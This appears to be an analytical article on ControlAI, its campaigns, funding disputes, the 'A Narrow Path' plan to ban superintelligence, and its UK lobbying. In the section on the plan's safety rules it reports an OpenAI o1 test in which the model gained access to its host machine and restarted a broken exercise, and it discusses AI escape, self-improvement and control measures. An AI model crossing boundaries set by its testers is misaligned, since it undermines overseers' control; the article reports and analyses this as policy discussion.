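# ControlAI and its campaign to ban superintelligence

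## Origins, early campaigns, ties to Conjecture and funding

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a ban on building superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023 and still runs it. Its staff work from London and, more recently, Washington, where they brief lawmakers, draft bills, buy advertising and talk to journalists. They want national laws and, above those, an international agreement. Their case, as summarised in ControlAI's profile of its founder, *Andrea Miotti*, is that AI experts think superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

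Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. ControlAI sometimes defines it more narrowly, as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI beyond human control kills everyone. ControlAI's *About Us* argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so building it would put the species at risk. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the group's April 2026 plan, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that most people they talk to find this argument intuitive and had never heard it before.

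Many researchers share the worry but oppose the ban because they think someone can work out how to build ASI safely. Miotti and his two co-authors acknowledge this in a footnote to *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the version they posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk. They reply that experts do not widely agree on any particular scheme for safe ASI, whereas everyone can agree that ASI will not kill anyone if nobody builds it. That is true, but people can agree that not building ASI is safe and still disagree about whether the safety is worth the sacrifice. Miotti and his colleagues themselves consider the sacrifice large, since a ban would mean much slower progress in general-purpose AI and the loss of the economic and military advantages that go with it.

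The expert opinion ControlAI cites is mostly a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* gives the full wording. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention prohibition, and some of its signatories run the companies ControlAI wants to stop. Miotti and colleagues call it a rare case of candour, but they think it is becoming less persuasive. Politicians, they say, see a single signature from years ago as weak, and not how someone who feared the death of everyone would behave.

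### Bletchley and Brussels

ControlAI took shape in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. According to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group targeted "Responsible Scaling Policies", in which companies commit to having certain tests and safeguards in place before they train or release a stronger model. The major AI companies were promoting these policies, and ControlAI wanted to stop governments from endorsing them at the summit.

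It described them as freedom to scale up AI "without limits or guardrails". That was unfair to Anthropic's September 2023 policy, which tied further scaling to safety measures, though Anthropic had written its own rules and could change them. ControlAI also wrote that the companies admitted to a 10–25% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) wiping out humanity. The range matches a remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone, and Amodei was not speaking for the other companies.

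ControlAI claims large results for a group that was only a few weeks old. It says that it made AI a front-page subject in the UK, kept any endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, and turned the government against them, to the point that the prime minister declined to use the term when asked. It also counts the prime minister's speech recognising extinction risk as an achievement. The events may well have happened as described, but it is much less clear who caused them. Rishi Sunak gave that speech on 26 October 2023 and quoted the CAIS statement, which was five months old by then and which ControlAI had no part in.

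*Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from another group that had billboards in London, credited ControlAI, then a newcomer, with "bigger campaigning" in the city. It also reported a poll that ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. So the idea of a ban was in ControlAI's material from the start, which is relevant to a later dispute about its honesty.

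ControlAI's next campaign, in November and December 2023, concerned the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Late in the negotiations, Germany, France and Italy proposed loosening the rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, and relying on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, attributed the proposal to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, two European companies that make such models. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argued that an exemption would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and make small firms liable for harms caused by models they had not built.

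The exemption failed, and the Act that negotiators agreed in December puts special duties on foundation models trained with more than a set amount of computation. ControlAI says it "defeated" the exemption. But a group of AI experts sent the German government much the same warning on 28 November, and ControlAI offers no evidence to separate its own effect from theirs.

### The deepfake campaign

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI worked on deepfakes, which it defined as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. The definition excluded satire and parody. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) argues that a law aimed only at the people who make deepfakes would have to be enforced against far too many people, because a few companies supply the AI systems but billions of people have access to products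 that use them. The group therefore wanted obligations at every level of the supply chain.

Making or spreading a deepfake would become a crime, and victims could sue for damages. AI developers would have to show that they had used reasonable techniques to stop their systems producing sexual or fraudulent fakes, that these techniques were hard to get round, and that their training data held no illegal material such as images of child abuse. Companies that give people access to generative AI would have to show reasonable efforts to detect and block attempts to make such fakes. ControlAI compared these measures to the way society fights child abuse material and malware.

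The duty on developers has the widest reach and would affect AI development well beyond deepfakes. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, so a developer who had to prove that this was hard might be unable to publish the model at all.

ControlAI cited polls from several countries, including a UK poll in which 86% supported a ban on deepfakes and 5% opposed it. A margin that large shows that people dislike deepfakes, but it is little evidence of whether they would want AI developers held liable.

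ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 UK legislators endorsed the group's policy, from Westminster and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Miriam Cates on the Conservative right. ControlAI offered MPs who wanted to do more a draft amendment to attach to existing legislation, or a complete bill, written with parliamentary lawyers, to introduce as a private member's bill (one from a lawmaker outside the government, which rarely passes without the government's support). It later used both a public list of supporters and a ready-made bill in its campaign on superintelligence. At least one politician, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, is listed as a supporter of both campaigns.

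ControlAI's role in the wider coalition is less certain. It says it "spearheaded" a global alliance called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. But the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also works on AI risk, writes in *Combatting Deepfakes* that it launched the campaign itself in February 2024, and names ControlAI as one of many supporters, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. The same month, more than 850 AI experts, industry officials and advocates signed an open letter asking for criminal penalties and for duties on developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024).

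On legislation, ControlAI lists a motion in the Scottish Parliament that supported it by name, a policy report, and draft bills for the UK and the US, but no statute. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the UK Parliament has since made it an offence to create or request a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The Act does not include the campaign's distinctive demand, which was liability for developers.

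### Why it dropped everything else

Since the end of 2024 ControlAI has campaigned only on extinction risk. When Miotti discussed *A Narrow Path*, the policy plan ControlAI published in October 2024, on the London Futurists podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI*, the hosts read out ControlAI's promise to control deepfakes, scaling and foundation models, which was still on its website.

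The official reason is that different kinds of public concern lead to different kinds of law. A ban on ASI would be expensive for any government that championed it, so officials would face constant pressure to settle for something milder. Miotti and colleagues argue that only one belief is strong enough to resist that pressure, namely that humanity will not survive unless governments prevent ASI. They think a general dislike of AI is not enough and can do harm by producing weak rules aimed at the wrong things. Their cautionary example is environmentalism, which they say attracted anyone with warm feelings about nature, got mixed up with anti-capitalism, and ended up opposing nuclear power. This is a hostile history of a movement whose successes include the treaty protecting the ozone layer, though that treaty rather supports their point because it addressed one narrow problem.

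Gabriel Alfour, one of the plan's three authors, wrote in a February 2026 essay, *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, that ControlAI ran the short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". Those campaigns mentioned extinction risk along with many other things. ControlAI then raised money for a long campaign on ASI alone. It began with conventional policy work but could not tell how much difference this was making. In March 2025 it moved to the Direct Institutional Plan, in which it briefs lawmakers directly about extinction risk and asks each one to act.

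The two accounts are compatible, since a group can change its mind about strategy and find new donors in the same year. But in the first, the group narrowed its focus because of what it had learned, while the second suggests that at least some of the founders wanted to work on extinction from the beginning and took up other subjects because they could get money for them.

### The charge of bad faith

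Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, voiced that suspicion in the comments under Alfour's essay. Habryka wrote that the deepfake campaign seemed misleading because it greatly exaggerated the problem, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered atmosphere instead of arguments. Habryka guessed that ControlAI's leaders probably did not think deepfakes were so terrible and worked on them mostly to slow AI down. Habryka added that, leaving extinction risk aside, heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would fail any cost-benefit analysis.

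Alfour replied that a page for the public is not written in the style of LessWrong, and that the arguments were there for anyone who looked. Deepfakes make identity theft and fraud easier. People also use them to make pornography of others without consent, which most of the public finds abhorrent. One photograph or ten seconds of someone's voice is enough to make one, so private individuals are at risk as well as celebrities. The detailed case was in a separate policy report. Alfour then asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI considered deepfakes, and which passages exaggerated the problem. He also invited him to set out the cost-benefit argument. The tone was sharp enough that another reader reminded Alfour that his critics were allies.

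Habryka is partly right about the content of the campaign. ControlAI wrote that sexual deepfakes had risen by over 400% in a year and deepfake fraud by 3000%, but gave no starting figures, without which a percentage rise means very little. (The Future of Life Institute used the same two numbers.) But the paper describes specific harms and duties, so the complaint that it contained no arguments is overstated.

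The motive for the deepfake campaign is harder to establish. When asked whether it was sincere, Alfour replied with a question. Two months later, in April 2026, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* called the campaign "a sincere effort" in a footnote and expressed continuing pride in it. However, Alfour's remark about funding is the best evidence that the choice of subject was partly tactical. It does not show that anyone was lying about deepfakes, since people often choose from among the things they believe the one that somebody will pay for.

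ControlAI's leaders then faced a broader accusation on LessWrong, that they had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had strategically conflated extinction risk with other problems. Miotti quoted the accusation to rebut it. In another reply, he said Habryka had made "vague accusations against ControlAI for years" and asked for sources.

Miotti's defence is a list of times he and his colleagues spoke publicly about extinction. It starts in 2023 with his article in TIME, Connor Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September, and Leahy's appearance in a Cambridge Union debate in October. *A Narrow Path* and *The Compendium*, a long guide to the case for extinction risk, follow in October 2024. The remaining items, from October 2025 to May 2026, are testimony to committees of the Canadian Parliament, another TIME article, one in The Spectator, and appearances on the BBC and Al Jazeera.

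Miotti's list shows that the group did not hide its views on extinction. It is a weaker answer to the charge of conflation, which concerns what ControlAI told people while asking them to support something else. Miotti offers the list as only a few examples, but it includes nothing between October 2023 and October 2024, and the deepfake campaign ran during that gap. The charge depends on whether the 64 legislators knew, when they lent their names, that the group's larger worry was human extinction, and neither side has produced evidence on that. For the period since the end of 2024, the charge looks weak because ControlAI now talks to lawmakers only about extinction.

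### Conjecture

Miotti's list counts Leahy and Alfour as "us", though in 2023 they were running a different organisation, Conjecture, which they had founded in London in 2022 with Sid Black. EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022) describes it as a for-profit company doing research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most of its early staff, according to the same page, came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open language models. By February 2024 the company had grown from seven people to twenty, as Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, reported on its second birthday. Its work already included politics. Leahy mentions advising politicians, and *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside assessment of the company, has a section on his governance outreach.

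Miotti was Conjecture's head of strategy and governance before he founded ControlAI, according to an unreviewed draft article on Wikipedia. The source is weak, but nobody seems to dispute the claim. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Connor Leahy*, and is now ControlAI's US director. Miotti says Leahy has moved to Washington to lead the American work.

Alfour has a looser title but probably more influence in practice. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as an adviser to ControlAI. He describes himself as the originator of the Direct Institutional Plan, the core of the group's work since March 2025, and recalls being asked awkward questions "when raising funds for ControlAI". He also co-writes the budget, and together these roles make him closer to a member of the leadership than an adviser. *The Compendium* shows the same overlap, since Leahy, Alfour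 and Miotti wrote it with Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, who is now a policy researcher at ControlAI.

All of these ties are through individuals. Conjecture cannot own shares in the British ControlAI because a company of that type has none. Investing in Conjecture also did not make its backers funders of ControlAI. The EA Forum lists seven backers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They invested in a for-profit company at least a year before ControlAI existed.

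### Legal form and money

ControlAI has two legal bodies, both in forms suited to a group that works to change the law. In the UK it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits, in which members promise a small sum if the company fails and nobody receives dividends. It is not a registered charity, so charity law does not limit its political campaigning, but it does not get a charity's tax relief. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code for "social welfare" organisations. It may lobby without a cap, unlike an ordinary American charity, but its donors cannot claim a tax deduction for their gifts.

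Both legal forms require public filings, but neither requires the organisation to tell the public who its donors are. A British company must file yearly accounts and the names of its directors at Companies House, although a small company can leave out its income and spending. A 501(c)(4) must file a yearly return, open to public inspection, that lists its total income, total spending and the pay of its senior people. These filings may therefore show roughly how much money ControlAI has, but the public will learn where it came from only if ControlAI or a donor discloses it.

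ControlAI has written little about its funding. Alfour describes raising money for the superintelligence campaign without naming a donor or a sum, and the group's *About Us* page lists its staff and legal forms but not its funders. Replying to a reader below the April 2026 plan, a colleague of Miotti's said that ControlAI could grow about a hundredfold from its size at the time. The plan's largest budgets are $500 million and $1 billion a year, which would put the group's annual budget then at roughly $5 million to $10 million. This estimate relies on a passing remark, and the filed accounts would be a far better guide.

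In its plan, ControlAI invites individuals considering a gift of $100,000 or more to get in touch, and says that it is not set up to take smaller ones. One reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* thought this was a mistake for anyone hoping to build a mass movement. The reader wrote that hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 or $20 a month would bring in a great deal of money and a democratic legitimacy that large donors cannot supply.

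## The plan called "A Narrow Path"

Most of what ControlAI now asks lawmakers to do goes back to *A Narrow Path*, a plan it published in October 2024. The plan assumes that AI poses an extinction risk and aims for a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years. It also aims for a stable world in which countries have agreed on the response and no single country has forced it on the rest. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), two of whom used forum usernames, say they wrote the plan because they had found no other that tried to do all this.

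The plan assumes the risk is real, and *The Compendium*, published the same month, gives the argument for it. Roughly, *The Compendium* argues that companies are racing to build AI that can do whatever people can do. Engineers grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody knows beforehand what a new one will be able to do. *The Compendium* also argues that once AI can do AI research, it will improve far beyond the human level, and that nobody has a method for controlling the result.

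At a London Futurists webinar in November 2024, an audience member asked whether self-improving AI might hit a ceiling. *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024) includes a reply from Chris Scammell, who co-wrote *The Compendium*. Scammell wrote that there is no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, because chess programs are far better than any human player and humanity as a whole is far more capable than one person. That seems right, though it doesn't tell us whether current methods will surpass human ability.

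*A Narrow Path* is weaker on evidence. One commenter checked the factual claims in its introduction and judged about half of them accurate. The plan cites an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test for its claim that AI can rival humanity, and gives no source for its estimate of what superintelligence would cost. The commenter still thought both claims could well be true.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls the plan's 20-year figure "a forcing function". It made him and his co-authors check whether their measures would really hold for that long, rather than settle for measures that help a little. Governments also need many years to build institutions. Miotti and his co-authors expected superintelligence within three to 15 years, so the halt would outlast even their slowest estimate.

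### Safety

Phase 0, Safety, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence during those 20 years. It relies mainly on national laws, with a treaty to set common limits. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for any government, lists four prohibitions. The most basic bans AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The others cover ways AI could pass that limit without anyone noticing in time.

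One of the rules in "A Narrow Path" forbids AI to improve other AI. Miotti thinks no safety regime can work without this, because any limit becomes useless if AI can redesign its successors faster than people can follow. To spare ordinary software, "A Narrow Path" applies the rule only to "found systems", its term for AI that comes out of mathematical optimisation rather than code that a person wrote. Found systems may not improve other found systems. GPT-4 would have broken the rule if it had given considerable help in developing GPT-5, but developers could still use AI to design chips or transcribe their meetings.

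A reader in the forum thread thought this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. When ControlAI pointed to its narrow definition, the reply was that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. But people could still use ChatGPT for anything except building more AI. The rule would burden AI companies, whose engineers were already using their own models to speed up their work in 2024 and rely on them much more now.

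"A Narrow Path" also requires that AI be unable to escape its environment. Miotti's example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in September 2024 on a computer security exercise that happened to be broken. The model gained access to the machine hosting it, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that. It never left the server, but it crossed a boundary that its testers had set. ControlAI's brief would also let a regulator forbid AI from accessing outside systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator thought the access too broad. That could affect many AI agents that read their users' email or make purchases for them.

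The last prohibition is on "unbounded" AI, for which the developer cannot show in advance what the system will not do. Before a bridge opens, engineers can say how many cars it will carry, and Miotti wants the same for AI. He thinks this is fairly easy for a program that reads cancer scans, or for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. For a general model, the developer might have to prove that the training data contained no chemistry, which nobody could do for a model trained on much of the internet. A regulator would therefore either end up banning new general-purpose models or accept much weaker arguments than engineers give for bridges.

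A licensing system sits below these prohibitions. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, gives the figures used here, which count basic arithmetic operations (FLOP). The brief for other governments uses the same figures.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train | Explain how they will reduce risks and shut down an unsafe system |
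| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations per second | Track hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | State the purpose; approval is automatic without a significant gain in capability |

An independent national regulator would run this system. ControlAI wants governments to build the regulator out of the AI safety institutes that several already have. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases. In extreme cases, *A Narrow Path* would let it dissolve a company and auction the assets. For emergencies, the plan relies partly on developers and cloud companies to switch off a dangerous model. One forum reader worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them so much, and suggested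 letting the regulator switch models off directly.

### The rules applied to one model

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of the text it learns from), two to make a prediction and four to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, operations.

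That is six times the threshold for a training licence. The data centre would need a compute licence too. At exactly 10^17 operations per second, the training would take 19 years, and finishing in 100 days would require about 70 times that speed. Anyone building a product on the model would need an application licence. The four prohibitions would apply whatever the model's size.

The compute threshold is low. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can together perform about 10^17 operations per second, so the licensing requirement would cover many university clusters and ordinary businesses as well as the large AI companies.

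The training threshold has the opposite problem, since it weakens over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model as capable as one that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would then take 6 × 10^25 / 2^*t* operations *t* years later. After about two years and seven months, that falls below 10^25, and developers could train the model without a training licence.

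The board could keep lowering the threshold, but at that rate it would have to be around 10^22 after ten years, which those hundred chips could reach in little more than a day. After 20 years it would have to be around 10^19, which one chip could reach in less than three hours. Efficiency may not improve so steadily for so long, but this is a serious difficulty for a plan that has to last 20 years. Another forum reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithms from improving.

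Another challenge to compute limits is the computation that a model uses after training. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments had built their rules around the scale of training just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more calculation while answering. Miotti accepts the challenge but doesn't think it invalidates the limits. He calls compute the best available proxy for intelligence and wants a second test alongside it. Under that test, the regulator would treat an AI as having crossed the compute threshold if it outperforms human remote workers at their own tasks.

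I find this test more convincing than the threshold because it measures what people worry about. However, a regulator can estimate compute before training begins but can't compare an AI with remote workers until the AI exists.

### Stability

National laws might not survive if other countries raced ahead, so Phase 1 aims for an international system that can last under pressure. Its conditions include limits on the spread of dangerous AI, ways to verify that countries comply, and benefits for those that join. At some level of capability, the limits would bar companies from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it. Miotti argues that this protects privacy in the long run, since governments would need far more surveillance if dangerous AI were already in every home.

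"A Narrow Path" proposes an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would monitor stocks of compute and check that each country enforced the safety rules. According to a passage of the plan quoted by a webinar participant, the commission's Executive Board would resemble the UN Security Council, with vetoes for the permanent members.

Monitoring would start with large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. The plan would also cap each site's total computing power, so that inspectors could work out how long a cheating country would need to train a forbidden model. For example, a site running at 10^17 operations per second would take just over three years to reach 10^25 operations. Later, the chips themselves might verify that a training run had a licence. A country could try to spread its training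 over many sites, but Miotti replies that slow connections between them make this inefficient and that other members could impose sanctions.

To encourage countries to join, the plan proposes a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. GUARD would do advanced research that private companies could not, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. It would share its results with member countries once it had shown the results were safe. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive technology that could also be used as a weapon. Miotti answered that GUARD might release some results only to member governments. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the promise less valuable to a government that is unsure how much the others will trust it.

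Docker also asked how the US and China would agree. Miotti cited the IAEA, the ban on human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention, and said the alternative to cooperation was war between nuclear powers. The Convention is a mixed precedent because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, though it had no inspectors and Miotti's proposed treaty would. The plan also calls for regulators who are independent of politicians, and the Chinese system has little room for them. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model, since international inspectors work there alongside agencies that answer to the Communist Party.

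One member of the webinar audience worried about the veto, blaming it for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that countries would agree much faster if they could keep their vetoes. He suggested an initial treaty to secure the halt and a stronger one later. The history supports Whitfield, because the Baruch Plan would have removed the veto on punishing violators, and the Soviet Union objected to that.

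### Flourishing

With superintelligence blocked and a treaty in place, Phase 2 would develop the science needed to build powerful AI safely. Miotti compares the present state of knowledge to the study of heat before thermometers, when people put one hand in hot water and the other in cold and noted the difference. He wants governments, economists and computer scientists to begin by testing AI and people on the same real jobs. They could then work towards a theory that predicts a system's capabilities before anyone builds it. Developers would also write precise specifications of what a system must never do, and prove mathematically that at least its core parts obey them.

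Docker objected that inventions usually come before theories, as the steam engine did. Miotti agreed that companies can build AI without a theory, and are doing so. But he argued that, unlike a factory explosion, a mistake with superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it.

The plan would then allow "transformative AI", meaning AI that could automate most kinds of work while remaining a tool under human control. Miotti imagines something like AlphaFold for much of chemistry and biology. Societies would decide which jobs to keep for people and whether they wanted human political leaders.

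Phase 0 bans superintelligence, but the science needed to determine where superintelligence begins only matures in Phase 2. Miotti admits that nobody can draw that line yet. He proposes regulating what can be observed now, such as compute, escapes and AI-led AI research. He would also start on cruder measurements immediately and let courts settle borderline cases. Laws often work this way, but the plan would in practice ban a good deal of AI that is not superintelligent, to leave a margin for error.

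### Power and delay

The plan's safeguards would give governments a lot of power. Docker suggested to Miotti that many people would find such control over technology authoritarian. Miotti replied that people aren't allowed to build nuclear bombs in their backyards either, and few call that tyranny. The comparison works for the largest training runs, but less well for a hundred chips in a university basement.

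A questioner at the webinar feared that a few states or people could entrench themselves before the later phases began. Whitfield answered that work on Phase 1 could start early, and that governments that had halted AI development could stand up to the technology companies. He addressed corporate power but said little about the power of governments. Miotti accepts that transformative AI concentrates power by default, and presents GUARD as the remedy because it commits members to sharing. Yet GUARD would hold the world's most powerful AI. One forum reader described the idea as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project, with "a ban on competitors".

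Members of the webinar audience asked whether limits on AI would also limit its help with climate change. Wood replied that narrow AI could make decisive contributions. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which proposes a similar treaty, would also let companies build more general AI if they could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. *A Narrow Path* has no such number, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate a risk that small today.

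Miotti goes further and says that society could automate the vast majority of labour without superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his view that AI as generally capable as a human is already "in the danger territory". Narrow tools might eventually do most of the work, but someone would have to build a great many of them. ControlAI admits in its 2026 plan that a ban would mean much slower progress, which seems closer to the truth.

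### Later versions

ControlAI has since turned the plan into shorter demands for individual countries. *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks for a ban on the "deliberate development" of superintelligence and on precursors, including automated AI research and hacking. The word "deliberate" makes the ban easier to defend, but a company could say it was aiming at something else, so the rules on precursors matter more. The bill ControlAI drafted for the UK came out of this work.

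The larger change was in which countries ControlAI wanted to act first. In its March 2025 submission, it urged the Trump administration to negotiate "the biggest deal in human history", in which other countries would accept American standards and help to pay for AI security. Later that year it published *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposed that a coalition of smaller powers act without waiting for the United States or China. The coalition would restrict trade with countries that kept pursuing superintelligence, and try to grow until the superpowers had reason to join.

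These countries have some leverage. Of the three companies that Docker named as the main players in the supply of AI chips, only Nvidia is American, while ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American research institute that wants a similar agreement, argues that a treaty can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services. But the US already has enormous numbers of chips, and many of the countries that would have to pressure it depend on it for defence.

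## Recruiting UK lawmakers and drafting a bill

ControlAI tries to change the law by talking to lawmakers one at a time. It began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024, when it knew none of them, and went public with the campaign in February 2025. About three of its staff do this work. They write to a lawmaker, arrange a meeting, explain why superintelligence might kill everyone, and ask the lawmaker to publicly support a short campaign statement. They later ask those who agreed for more, such as a speech, a debate or an amendment. This work is part of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, which also covers ministers, civil servants and journalists. ControlAI invites anyone to follow the plan in their own country.

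Gabriel Alfour explained the theory in his February 2026 essay. Most lawmakers, he argued, have never heard that AI might cause extinction. Miotti and colleagues report that this was true in most of their roughly 300 meetings with lawmakers in several countries. If they are right, one frank conversation is often enough. Alfour thinks most AI policy groups misjudge the problem by acting as if persuasion were the hard part. They worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can voice without seeming extreme.

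ControlAI runs the campaign like a sales operation, with a number for each step. A new graduate can take charge of one number and try to raise it, and Miotti and colleagues see "no danger" that such a person will be fooled about their progress. That is too confident, because the graduate could collect more signatures by asking people to sign something milder.

### What supporters sign

The campaign statement is mild. Its supporters note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. They agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They want the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A forum user called lgonza and a co-author reproduced the statement in full in a 2026 assessment of the campaign.

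The statement does not ask for a ban. Supporters need only accept that eminent people have warned that AI could cause extinction, not believe it themselves. The promise of regulation comes from Labour's election manifesto, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel pointed out in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A Labour MP who signs therefore takes little political risk, because they are asking a Labour government to do what it promised.

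Some prominent supporters ask for much less than ControlAI does. One of them, the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, told a Lords debate in January 2026 that he wanted an agreed definition of human-level AI and better international coordination, but not a ban. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Baroness Berger as "leading the charge" through ControlAI. For her, success meant serious investment in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails.

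### Counting the supporters

ControlAI had just over 20 supporters when it published the Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025. It passed 100 that December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Later counts were 112 in February 2026 (Alfour), 120 in April (Miotti and colleagues) and 125 on 5 May (lgonza and the co-author). At the end of July, Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125". ControlAI gained about nine supporters a month for most of 2025, about five a month over the winter, and apparently very few after that. It may have run out of easy recruits, or its staff may have been busy with the bill.

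Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 were at Westminster and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which makes about 47 MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the Commons. A critic who replied to Alfour's essay had counted 35 MPs, or about 5%.

ControlAI says that roughly one in two lawmakers it briefs signs. Its exact rate, 48.5%, covers only lawmakers who were not yet supporters when their meeting began, and it excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. Alfour reported 112 supporters and just over 150 briefings, a ratio of about 75%, which is higher because it counts all supporters. If 48.5% of 150 lawmakers signed after a briefing, that accounts for about 73 supporters. The other 39 or so, about a third of the total, must have signed by email or before their meeting started.

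This fits poorly with the theory that conversations are what persuade lawmakers. Perhaps an email is enough to inform some of them, but a lawmaker who signs after reading one may not have thought about the subject for long. The 48.5% also covers only lawmakers willing to meet, who were probably more open to the argument than their colleagues.

### Debates and an amendment

ControlAI's supporters have raised superintelligence in Parliament, mostly in the Lords. Peers held two short debates on it in January 2026, in which a minister had to reply but nobody voted. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. He asked the government to acknowledge the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence on British soil and pursue a treaty. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Ritchie, a Labour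 peer, credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking about an international moratorium. Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister supported one, and the other five doubted or opposed it. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI, including the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea develop superintelligence first. Hunt replied that countries had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in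 times at least as turbulent, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

The split counts against Alfour's theory. Tarassenko, Neville-Jones and Markham knew about the danger and took it seriously. They disagreed about whether a ban could work, and telling them about extinction risk again would not settle that.

Ministers' replies were polite but noncommittal. The government, answering a question on 26 January, noted continuing debate about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later Lord Leong, replying to Baroness Berger, told peers that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). The government's policy throughout was for existing regulators to regulate most AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave the developers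 of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

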